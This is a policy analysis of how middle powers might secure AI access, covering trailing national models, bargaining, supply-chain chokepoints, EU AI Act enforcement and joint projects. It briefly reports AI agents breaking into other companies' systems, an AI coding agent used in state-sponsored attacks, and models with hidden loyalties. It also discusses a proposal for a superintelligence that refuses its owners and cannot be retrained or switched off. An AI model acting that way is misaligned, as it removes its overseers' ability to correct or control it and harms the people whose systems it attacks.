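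*Against Comparative Advantage* answers the sceptics with the history of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to make machinery instead. The country had no iron ore reserves, little domestic demand and a neighbour, Japan, with the world's most efficient steelmaker. Because of that advice, the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan for POSCO, the planned steelworks at Pohang. President Park Chung-hee went ahead anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its costs were below Nippon Steel's. The Bank later admitted it had not expected South Korea to change its comparative advantage.

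POSCO's story is a fair warning against treating today's shortage of chips and talent as permanent, but it is a weaker basis for a forecast. One success is little evidence of the odds, because failed steelworks get less attention. POSCO also won by making a familiar product more cheaply, for customers who did not need a new version every few months. The AI equivalent is building last year's model at a low price, which cost trends already allow.

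The essay proposes state-backed laboratories that advance open models and give their countries a fallback, while access to American frontier models stays the priority. It does not recommend racing for the frontier. Its author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money.

A latecomer's chances would improve if the frontier slowed down. Costs cannot keep growing at the present rate for 12 years, the time between the World Bank's advice and its praise of POSCO, because even at the slower rate of 2.4 times a year they would rise more than 36,000-fold. Woodward and Rogoyski see signs that power, capital and data are already starting to limit growth. Once the leaders' costs stop rising, a developer with a steady budget will no longer fall further behind each year. However, AI that speeds up its own development could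 widen the gap long before then.

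## What a trailing national model can and cannot check

Even a national developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget would be about a year behind them, and few national programmes have that much money. A model a year behind is still good enough for some work, such as translating a ministry's letters, which takes far less skill than finding the flaws in a power company's software before a foreign intelligence service does.

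### Fallback and bargaining power

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about AI and middle powers, described three risks of importing AI in *Import Imperatives*, an essay from early 2026. A supplier may raise its prices or sell a weaker product. It may ration its service when computing power is short, much as oil exporters ration oil. Or it may cut the country off. For the first risk, Leicht suggests a cheap remedy, software that lets customers switch between suppliers' models. Against rationing, he suggests buying from providers in several countries and owning more chips. Only the third risk calls for a model that no foreign government can withdraw.

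A fallback of this kind has to keep essential services running to a tolerable standard, but governments often do not know what that standard is. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, many have not yet decided which uses can run on "good enough" AI and which need frontier models.

A fallback also protects a country much as a public model protects a single customer, and it limits political demands as well as prices. Suppose the best foreign service is worth 100 to a country each year and its fallback is worth 60. The country would still have 60 if it refused the supplier's terms, so it would accept a price of up to 40, or a political demand that does it as much harm. With a fallback worth only 20, it would accept up to 80. These are upper limits. If the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly,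 the supplier would get 20 in the first case and 40 in the second. Competition among American companies also keeps prices down, but it does not protect the country when the US government makes the demand.

| Situation | Frontier service | Fallback | Most the supplier can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Poor fallback | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Good fallback, some years later | 200 | 80 | 120 |

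In the last row, the national developer has improved its model by a third, yet the supplier can demand three times as much as before because the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives has grown. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium". The fallback still guarantees the country 80, but that is a shrinking share of what AI could be worth.

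The fallback may come closer to the frontier on some tasks than on others. Its value of 60 might consist of 50 for translation and office work, where it matches the frontier, and 10 for cyber defence, where the frontier service is worth 50. The country then has no reason to pay a foreign supplier for translation or office work, but the supplier can charge up to the full difference of 40 for cyber defence.

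The example also assumes that refusing a deal doesn't reduce the fallback's value. Leicht expects AI to make competition so intense that companies with slightly weaker systems lose customers to rivals with better ones, as already happens in high-frequency trading. If so, a fallback worth 60 when everyone has similar AI might be worth only 40 once foreign rivals have the best, and the supplier could demand 60.

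### Confidential work and in-house expertise

Secure government use requires the least capability, as the Swiss canton of Ticino found with its translation model. The model only has to do the task acceptably, on machines and with weights that the government controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses like this one, where jurisdiction and security matter more than cost. Leicht would also build high-security data centres for national-security work, but would fill them with foreign developers' models under suitable contracts. Officials would get better tools but would have to trust weights that someone else had trained.

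Judging other developers' claims depends more on expert people than on owning a good model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities a week after its release, before the date its developer, Moonshot AI, had set for publishing the full weights. Britain had no comparable model of its own, but it had skilled testers, computing power and access to Kimi K3.

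Building a model teaches things that testing doesn't, such as what a training run costs, how it goes wrong and which safety measures are practical. A government that employs people with this experience is harder to mislead. But it can gain most of that knowledge from a modest model, and getting access to other developers' models is the harder problem. Owning a mediocre British model would not have persuaded Anthropic to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

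### Defence against AI-enabled attacks

How good the defenders' AI must be depends on how good the attackers' AI is. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and broke into a few of the organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on tests in which models tried to carry out a simulated attack against a company. The leading public models could barely begin the attack at first, but a year and a half later they got more than halfway through it, and a full attempt cost about £65.

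Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A country can fix many of these with an ordinary model or without one. Unknown flaws are different because whoever finds one first can exploit or repair it. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite, and developers repaired it before anyone exploited it.

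Leicht argues that a country needs AI at least as good as its adversaries have, and that those adversaries will get near-frontier systems by stealing models, jailbreaking them or downloading open ones. A national model weaker than the best open-weight model is therefore weaker than what a well-organised criminal group can run. To keep up with its adversaries, a government should use the strongest model it can get, whoever made it.

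A trailing national model may also find flaws too late. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Suppose attackers get an equally capable open-weight model six months after a frontier model appears. Defenders with immediate access have six months to find and repair flaws, and those who wait two months have four. A country that relies on a national model a year behind the frontier would start six months after the attackers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that middle powers would do better to work together, as they did in earlier cyber crises. For example, countries with early access could share repairs with those that lack it.

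### Deterrence

A trailing model does least to deter a state with far stronger AI. In the bargaining example, it reduces what that state can gain by threatening a cut-off, but unlike a small nuclear arsenal, it gives the weaker country no means of hurting the stronger one.

Stanford FSI's memo suggests that AI sovereignty may increasingly deter others from cutting a country off. It lists critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and a large market as sources of leverage, none of which requires a national model. It also warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

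A state with a very large lead might not need to threaten a cut-off, because it could break into the weaker country's networks, or its companies could take over that country's markets. The fallback would then be worth much less than 60, and owning it would not make up the difference.

### When a trailing model matters

Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. They define one of the four scenarios, Chokepoint World, as fast progress with a large gap. The table places the other three where their names fit best. The remarks on trailing models apply the bargaining example and are not Carnegie's.

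| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage: a trailing model is a good fallback, but so are many free ones | Tiered Access: free models are poor substitutes, and a national developer has time to improve |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die: free models keep up, while a model built once soon becomes outdated | Chokepoint World: the fallback covers only a small part of what the country loses |

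When the premium is small, a country can easily get a fallback, so paying to build one adds little. A country's own model protects it least in Chokepoint World, where it needs protection most. There, one or a few companies have learned to block distillation and keep their methods secret, so others cannot copy their systems. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict access. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers facing this future to secure a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

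Tiered Access offers the best case for a national developer. If the frontier moves slowly, a public investment does not lose its value within months, and a patient follower might narrow the gap. But slow progress with a large gap may be uncommon. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that pace and gap are linked, since training on ever more compute could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. That makes fast progress with a large gap more likely than if the two were independent.

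Late 2026 has features of several scenarios. Progress is fast, but for chat and routine programming the advantage of the best models is small enough that many customers choose cheaper Chinese ones. For finding and exploiting software flaws, the advantage was still large in July, when Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models. A trailing model can therefore protect a country's offices fairly well but its cyber defence poorly.

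### Leicht's case against national champions

Leicht thinks national developers that stay behind the frontier, which he calls sub-frontier champions, can harm the countries that support them. His examples are Mistral and Cohere. The first harm is financial. If following the leaders costs a steady share of their growing spending, the followers would need more money every year. They would have little prospect of large profits to repay it, because most of the revenue goes to the companies at the very front.

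The second harm is to political attention. A government that ignores AI may change course after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will hear that the project is going well and wait another year. Admitting failure would be embarrassing, so officials answer each warning by pointing to the project. Leicht considers this the most dangerous position because the failure is so slow.

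The third harm comes from protecting the developer. A government may try to guarantee it customers by burdening foreign products with regulation, giving tax advantages to users of the domestic one, or reserving public contracts for it. Companies and public bodies then have to use worse tools. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who struggle with a domestic substitute for Zoom at the start of meetings, then give up and phone instead.

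The financial argument is strong, since a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind each year as the leaders' costs grow. South Korea is mixed evidence on attention. The government did not start waiting because of its contest, but the far larger project it now plans suggests that officials did not become more modest either. The evidence on forced tools is thin. An anecdote about video conferencing does not measure lost productivity, and a government can fund a developer without requiring anyone to use its products. Leicht himself recommends limited support that does not discriminate against imports.

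He also concedes that a country could keep a fast follower "somewhere in your orbit of close and dependable allies" and fall back on it after a cut-off. Mistral, the French developer, might survive as a joint fallback for Europe, with several governments sharing the cost. On this view, it is useful to Belgium or Portugal, and neither needs to build its own.

More broadly, Leicht advises countries to import frontier AI through long-term agreements in which they host data centres in return for guaranteed access. He wrote the essay as a counterpart to a report, co-written with Winter-Levy and others, on how the United States could export more AI to its allies. The Carnegie paper is therefore not independent support for his position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, which Leicht wrote with Dean Ball in February 2026, similarly urges middle powers to compete on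 adopting AI and warns them not to wait for a sovereign solution.

Leicht has since become more open to a joint frontier model as a last resort. In February he thought middle powers were exceedingly unlikely to build one. A week after the June cut-off, he estimated that a group of allied democracies could do it for about $500 billion over four years, and said that only such a project would guarantee them access. He still doubted that their treasuries would pay, and preferred close integration with American companies. By October he was arguing that Europe should tie its strength in industrial AI to American frontier developers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) replied in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would deepen Europe's capture. Leicht's shift does not weaken his objection to trailing national models, because the joint project would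 aim at the frontier.

### A national model or a downloaded one?

Any government can already download a fallback model. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* points to Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, which briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Anyone can download it free and adapt it to any language. Its much larger successor, Kimi K3, is stronger than most national models, and a country that adopts it pays nothing for development. K3 needs at least 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to load, compared with four for South Korea's A.X K1. Twenty chips is a small purchase for a government, but serving a whole country would take many more.

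Leicht says that nobody can stockpile AI capability. Downloaded weights are a partial exception, but they become outdated, and Beijing could stop the supply of new Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might do so if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Chatham House also considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

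The bargaining example shows what a national developer could add. Suppose the frontier service is worth 100 in the first year, 140 in the second and 180 in the third, and Chinese releases stop after the first year. A copy downloaded in the first year stays at 60, so the most a supplier can extract rises from 40 to 80 and then 120. A developer that kept its model at 60 percent of the frontier would limit this to 40, 56 and 72, so it would be worth up to 24 to the country in the second year and 48 in the third.

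If the releases continue at the same quality, the developer adds nothing as a fallback. A government that saw a one-in-five chance that the releases would stop would therefore value the developer at about 5 in the second year, before subtracting its cost. This calculation favors the developer, because staying at 60 percent requires a budget that grows with the frontier.

A cheaper form of insurance is to keep copies of the best open models, enough chips to run them, and a team able to continue training them on new data. The team could keep the last downloaded model from going out of date as quickly, without training a new one from scratch. Christian Cyron and Jitsev go further in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, arguing that Europe should create its own supply of open models, which would remove the dependence on Beijing if Europe could pay for it.

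A government can inspect the data and code behind a model trained at home and vet the staff who built it. For confidential work, this gives it less reason to fear a hidden loyalty than it would have with an adapted foreign model. That advantage matters more for an intelligence service than for a tax office, and it is a better argument for a small, well-understood national model than for a race to build a large one.

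### What it would have changed in June 2026

Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for AI sovereignty after the American order of 12 June, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A trailing national model would have made little difference to most of those who lost access. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. Businesses that had already built it into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, but Anthropic's older models and those of its American rivals were better substitutes than any national model.

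Cyber defenders suffered the more serious loss. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The company had reported that a preview version had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No national model could do that work, so even a country with its own developer would have had to wait for Washington.

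An independent testing laboratory might have helped allied governments argue their case, and it would not have needed a national model. If testers in London or Paris had known which flaws were involved, they could have checked during the ban whether other models found the same ones, a check Anthropic later ran. Their result would have carried more weight than the company's own.

A national model would have mattered much more if the order had covered every American model and lasted a year. Even then, most offices would probably have done better with a downloaded Chinese model, unless their government had forbidden it.

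### Models that nobody outside can use

All of this applies to models that developers sell or publish. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do that, a fallback gives a country no bargaining power over those models, because it cannot refuse to buy what is not for sale.

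The gap would also be larger than a comparison of public models shows. Suppose a national model is 12 months behind the best public model, and the best internal model is four months ahead of the public one. At the pace METR measured, the internal model could handle tasks about 22 times as long as the national model could, while the best public model could handle tasks only 10 times as long. National developers could not train their models on the internal model's answers, and testers could not examine it for hidden loyalties.

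The owners of a stronger model could use it in ways that affect other countries, such as research, trading or hacking. Asterisk reports that American firms and agencies seem to have used their early access to Mythos mainly to strengthen their defences, but also cites early media reports that the National Security Agency may have used it for offensive operations. A trailing model might help a country notice an intrusion afterwards, but it could not show what the stronger model was capable of. People who have trained and tested large models could at least make sense of a whistleblower's account or a partly redacted risk report, and a government can employ such people even if the model they build is mediocre.

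## Leverage from supply chains, regulation and market access

A country without a frontier model may still control something that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Union can close a market of about 450 million people to a developer that breaks its rules. A national fallback model cannot replace the models that developers keep for internal use, but control over chips might give a country some influence over those models, because developers need new chips to train and run them too.

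### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence, a term from Farrell and Newman (2019). In large international networks that carry money, goods and data, a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

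The government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner. The United States and its allies had them for the network that banks use to send one another payment messages, so together they could watch transactions and exclude whole countries. The American government could also make internet companies hand over data, but in 2019 it had no comparable way to make them cut off other countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic cut off its foreign customers.

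Governments can easily misjudge their own positions in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and compares countries' positions in it with 117 policy documents. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one involves production on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. Neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself gives a government control. Liu and Turobov also found that national strategies tend to name language models and investment sums while overlooking materials, packaging and networking equipment. As a result, some governments base their plans on models they do not have and ignore their existing supply chain positions.

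### Who controls which step

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can block everyone downstream. Akimitsu found that the AI industry is far more concentrated in hardware than in models, and several of the tightest chokepoints are in middle powers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | What limits independent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | American parts, licences and export law |
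| Making chips that other companies design | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% | Need for American protection against China |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC | close to 90% | Need for American protection against China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | nearly 100% among the three | An American competitor, and reliance on American troops |
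| Data-centre sites and energy | United Arab Emirates and many others | about 10% of frontier compute is outside the United States and China | American chips and operators, and many rival sites |

If the Netherlands stopped ASML's deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. American AI developers would be affected only later, when chip production failed to grow. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who work on site with customers' machines would have a faster effect. But many of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands would hurt other middle powers before it hurt Anthropic or OpenAI.

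TSMC's share of the market for making other companies' chips rose from 72 to 75 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung was second with 6.4 percent. These figures include older kinds of chip, so they understate TSMC's hold on the most advanced ones. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* notes that Intel and Samsung both had devices with newest-generation chips on the market early in the year, before TSMC did. TSMC's share still grew, so a rival process is not enough to replace it soon.

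High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Akimitsu gives this three-company market a concentration index of 4,174, which means the largest supplier must have between 45 and 57 percent of the market. South Korea is home to two of the three suppliers, so it could cause a serious shortage. To do so, it would have to order both to give up sales during a boom, and Micron, the third supplier, would gain customers that might not return to them.

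A price rise would put little pressure on anyone, because each component is a small part of the final cost. If a part accounts for 2 percent of a chip's price, doubling the part's price makes the chip 2 percent more expensive. Akimitsu concludes that the main danger is losing the part altogether. A government that wants to use a chokepoint therefore has to stop sales, which also hurts its own company.

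Energy and sites are easier to replace. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and cheap power to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and obtained privileged access to American technology in return. A host government could in theory cut the power, but it would lose the investment and its future chip deliveries, and the operator could build elsewhere. Hosting servers also doesn't guarantee access to the models that run on them, since the June order applied to foreigners everywhere, regardless of where the servers were.

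### How much leverage ASML gave the Dutch

If any middle power can use a chokepoint, the Netherlands should be able to. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests this through interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about their talks from 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China some of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are older than its best machines but can still make fairly advanced chips.

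In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China, partly to show the Dutch that it would bear some of the losses. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and Dutch controls followed in June. The Dutch manufacturer ASML kept shipping to China under licences for months after that, and China's share of its sales of immersion lithography machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. The Dutch initially seemed to have won both an American concession and a profitable delay.

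Dylan's interviews suggest otherwise. The United States would not have imposed the October controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and both sides had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they objected, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024. In October 2023 the United States had also extended its own controls to less advanced ASML machines containing any amount of American content. It could have gone further at any time by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology, a power that one official called a "pistol on the table". No former American official whom Dylan interviewed named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back.

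The reason is ASML's own supply chain. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source for the most advanced machines, and ASML builds those machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. A Dutch halt could badly hurt American chip supply, but an American response could stop ASML from making the machines at all. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace the asset, would lose more than the middle power from a halt, and could not force the middle power to back down by escalating. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

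This is only one case, in which the Dutch were resisting a demand about China. They never threatened to stop supplying American allies, so the officials' lack of fear shows how unlikely they thought such a threat was, and is weaker evidence of what it would have achieved. The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances. That gave the Dutch some influence, but they can't count on it under every president.

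Their behaviour in 2026 supports Dylan's reading. Twelve days after the June order, while it was still in force, the Netherlands had agreed to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip, mineral and AI supply chains. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reports that it did so despite tension over restrictions in the American MATCH Act. The EU joined a few days later, after initial French opposition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which warned that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. It seems to have been aimed at a new Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers.

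The two superpowers have used such leverage more readily. The United States required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in 2025, then reversed the decision. China, which by Akimitsu's figures processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, restricted their export that year. In the truce that followed, Washington suspended a rule that had widened its export blacklist. China could hold out, as few middle powers could have, because it does not rely on the United States for its defence and has a vast economy of its own.

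### What the EU can demand of foreign developers

A regulator can act against a developer without harming a domestic company like ASML. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, and places extra duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including those based in the United States.

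The Commission gained its main powers over these models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Exclusion from the EU would be a much stronger threat if the developer earned a fifth of its turnover there, because it would lose $10 billion in sales every year. The loss would be smaller while computing power is scarce, because the developer could use its European capacity to serve customers elsewhere.

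Enforcement of the EU AI Act has started slowly. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After several AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that Brussels could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

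Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such lab incidents. Requests and investigations may still produce valuable information, so they are closer to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect than to a chokepoint. A recall would be much harder because it would take a model away from European hospitals and companies, as the American order did in June.

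The Act might also change the models that developers sell outside Europe, which is known as the Brussels Effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over whether it will. One side argues that AI differs from data protection. When the EU tightened its data-protection rules, companies rebuilt their systems and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that follows them in Europe will follow them everywhere. That is more plausible for safety training, which changes the weights, than for risk reports.

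### Rules in twenty middle-power jurisdictions

To find out how many other middle powers have similar rules, Schwab and colleagues selected twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that had no frontier developer at the end of July 2026. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and proposals and recorded each relevant provision separately, along with confirmed gaps. The provisions cover assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents.

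Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of these steps, and eleven address all four. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so regulators generally have to wait until somebody misuses it. Several countries have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

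The 22 percent figure is rough because it counts a sentence in a strategy document the same as a clause in a statute. The lack of evaluation duties is more significant, because without them even a government with excellent testers cannot make a developer hand over a model, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, but a developer could leave either market more easily than the EU's.

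### Closing the market

Governments can also use their countries' spending as leverage. Europe, for example, could withhold some of the huge sums it pays American cloud and software companies, although most of that money does not pay for AI. A sudden boycott would stop work in thousands of offices that run on those services. Switching suppliers as contracts expire would cause less disruption but put much less pressure on Washington during a crisis.

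Brookings proposes binding agreements under which middle powers buy from one another for hospitals, power grids and defence, where they care more about control than price. That would give their companies steady customers. Stanford FSI's workshop memo also says pooled purchasing has potential if the countries agree on common standards. It warns that Washington could break up such a group by offering its members separate deals.

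Taxes on technology companies are easier to introduce than boycotts, but the United States can retaliate. Canada planned to start collecting a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue in June 2025, and dropped it the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. The tax was not specific to AI, but Canada's reversal suggests that a country so dependent on American trade may back down under pressure.

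The EU has more economic weight, and its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The law defines coercion as a measure that a foreign government uses or threatens in order to change a particular decision by the EU or a member state. The June order made no demand of Europe, so it probably would not have qualified as coercion. The Commission's examination can also take about four months, and the member states must then vote, whereas the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The instrument suits a long dispute in which Washington makes access to AI conditional on, for example, weaker European regulation.

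### Four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sorts the options for middle powers into four strategies. One is specialisation, in which a country tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The country must guess correctly what AI will need in ten years and then keep the company that succeeds. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

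A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower in return for access to its technology, as the Emirates did. It gets good technology quickly but has little protection if the superpower's priorities change. Countries can also share by pooling money, rules and purchasing power, but they then have to agree with one another. Japan hedges by combining American chips and models with domestic ones for government services. Hedging requires skilled staff to make the systems work together, and a country that also uses Chinese suppliers may attract suspicion from all sides.

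Leverage matters in all four strategies, but the best kind depends on what the superpowers want. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* distinguishes a world where they guard AI as a weapon from one where they sell it freely, like oil. If they sell it, a middle power needs only enough income to buy it, which almost any successful export can provide. If they guard it, a middle power must be both hard to replace and trusted to prevent leaks. Threatening to cut off a superpower's chips would damage that trust.

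### Trading support against China for access

Tom Davidson, writing in Forethought's newsletter, proposes a much bolder plan for a future in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States produces as much as 99 percent of the world's output. The United States needs its allies' chips, diplomacy and armed forces to stay ahead of China. Davidson thinks the allies should trade this help for the same commercial terms American companies get and comparable access for their militaries. He does not recommend that they build their own frontier models, because catching up seems very hard.

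The allies would need an alternative if Washington refused, and the only one Davidson finds convincing is being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He also suggests that the allies host data centres, invest in AI companies, and eventually demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. In the longer term, he wants them to insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help crush them.

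Davidson admits that switching to China is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. He has deeper doubts about the second stage. The AI's refusal would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off, so they would be permanently giving up power to an AI. The allies could not confirm this by inspecting the training run, because they would need to know whether the AI would win a fight with its owners. Empowering middle powers might also make war more likely, intensify competition and make it harder to stop the spread of biological weapons.

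The threat to supply China has another weakness. Taiwan holds the most valuable chokepoint, but it needs American help against China. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops. The Netherlands is freer to choose, but American law covers ASML's machines because they contain American components. If the allies did supply China instead, they would help another superpower towards the dominance they feared. The more modest parts of the plan, such as hosting data centres and buying shares, carry less risk. They give the companies a reason to argue for the allies in Washington, though the companies cannot overrule the American government.

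The Tony Blair Institute recommends keeping chokepoints within alliances as a deterrent rather than using them routinely. An unused threat does not encourage customers to find another supplier, which matters if, as Stanford FSI warned, such leverage works only once. How long the leverage lasts depends on the asset. A customer can move a data centre within a few years, but developing ASML's best machines took two decades and tens of billions of dollars. The United States faces the same limit, as Dylan found that some American officials hesitated to extend their controls because they feared allies would design American parts out of their products.

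### Compared with building a model

Regulation looks cheap beside model-building, while a new chokepoint costs far more than most national models.

| Approach | Public cost | Time to build | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's model contest | about $350 million | first models within a year | Keep basic services running after a cut-off |
| South Korea's frontier project | about $3.5 billion | starts in 2027 | Narrow the gap with Chinese open models, if it succeeds |
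| Enforcing the AI Act | 36 evaluators at the start | five years from proposal to enforcement | Obtain information, fine developers, restrict models |
| A new chokepoint like ASML's | tens of billions of dollars, partly private | about two decades | Threaten a slow but severe shortage |

These approaches do different things, so the cheapest isn't always the best value. Fines cannot keep a tax office running after a cut-off, and a trailing model cannot make Anthropic answer questions about an accident. A country that already has a chokepoint would probably do better to spend money protecting it than starting another mediocre model. Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future they examine, and Leicht calls them the most promising path for middle powers. Dylan's evidence suggests that both overrate how freely a government could use one. Twenty years is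 too long for a country without a chokepoint to wait for one, so joining others to regulate or buy AI is more realistic.

A fallback can also make a chokepoint more useful. Suppose a foreign government makes a demand that would cost a country 50 a year, and the country threatens to halt exports of a vital component. A halt would cost its own companies 20, and the foreign government would respond by withdrawing an AI service worth 100. With a fallback worth 60, the country would lose 40 from the withdrawal and 20 from the halt, which is more than the demand would cost, so it would do better to give in. With a fallback worth 80, it would lose only 40 in total, so its threat becomes believable. The better fallback could be a downloaded open-weight model, which would cost much less than a national one.

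A cut-off from chips would weaken this protection over time. South Korea is unusual because it makes the memory that goes into advanced AI processors. Its frontier project depends on 10,000 chips from Nvidia, which in turn depends on SK Hynix and Samsung for much of the memory in its chips. Brookings warns middle powers not to use such positions to apply pressure, since the United States could respond with chip licences, tariffs or threats to security ties. But it also sees the mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

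## Joint projects between countries

Noetra, a Japanese consortium backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to train models on about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to Brookings. South Korea's frontier project will have 10,000 chips of the same generation. If the two countries pooled their chips, South Korean researchers could use nearly four times as many as their government is paying for. A shared developer might also get close enough to the leading developers to act as a check on them, and it would add one capable developer instead of several.

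Proposals for sharing differ mainly over the role of the United States. Some exclude it, some put it in charge of a group of allies, and some bring in every country, including China.

### An Airbus or a CERN without the United States

Proposals for joint AI projects usually take Airbus or CERN as their model. France, Germany, Spain and Britain created the aircraft maker Airbus partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that Airbus now has most of the market. Members of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, share the cost of particle accelerators that no small country could afford, paying roughly in proportion to national income. They have one vote each and publish the results. An "Airbus for AI" would sell its models and answer to shareholders, while a "CERN for AI" would probably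 give them away.

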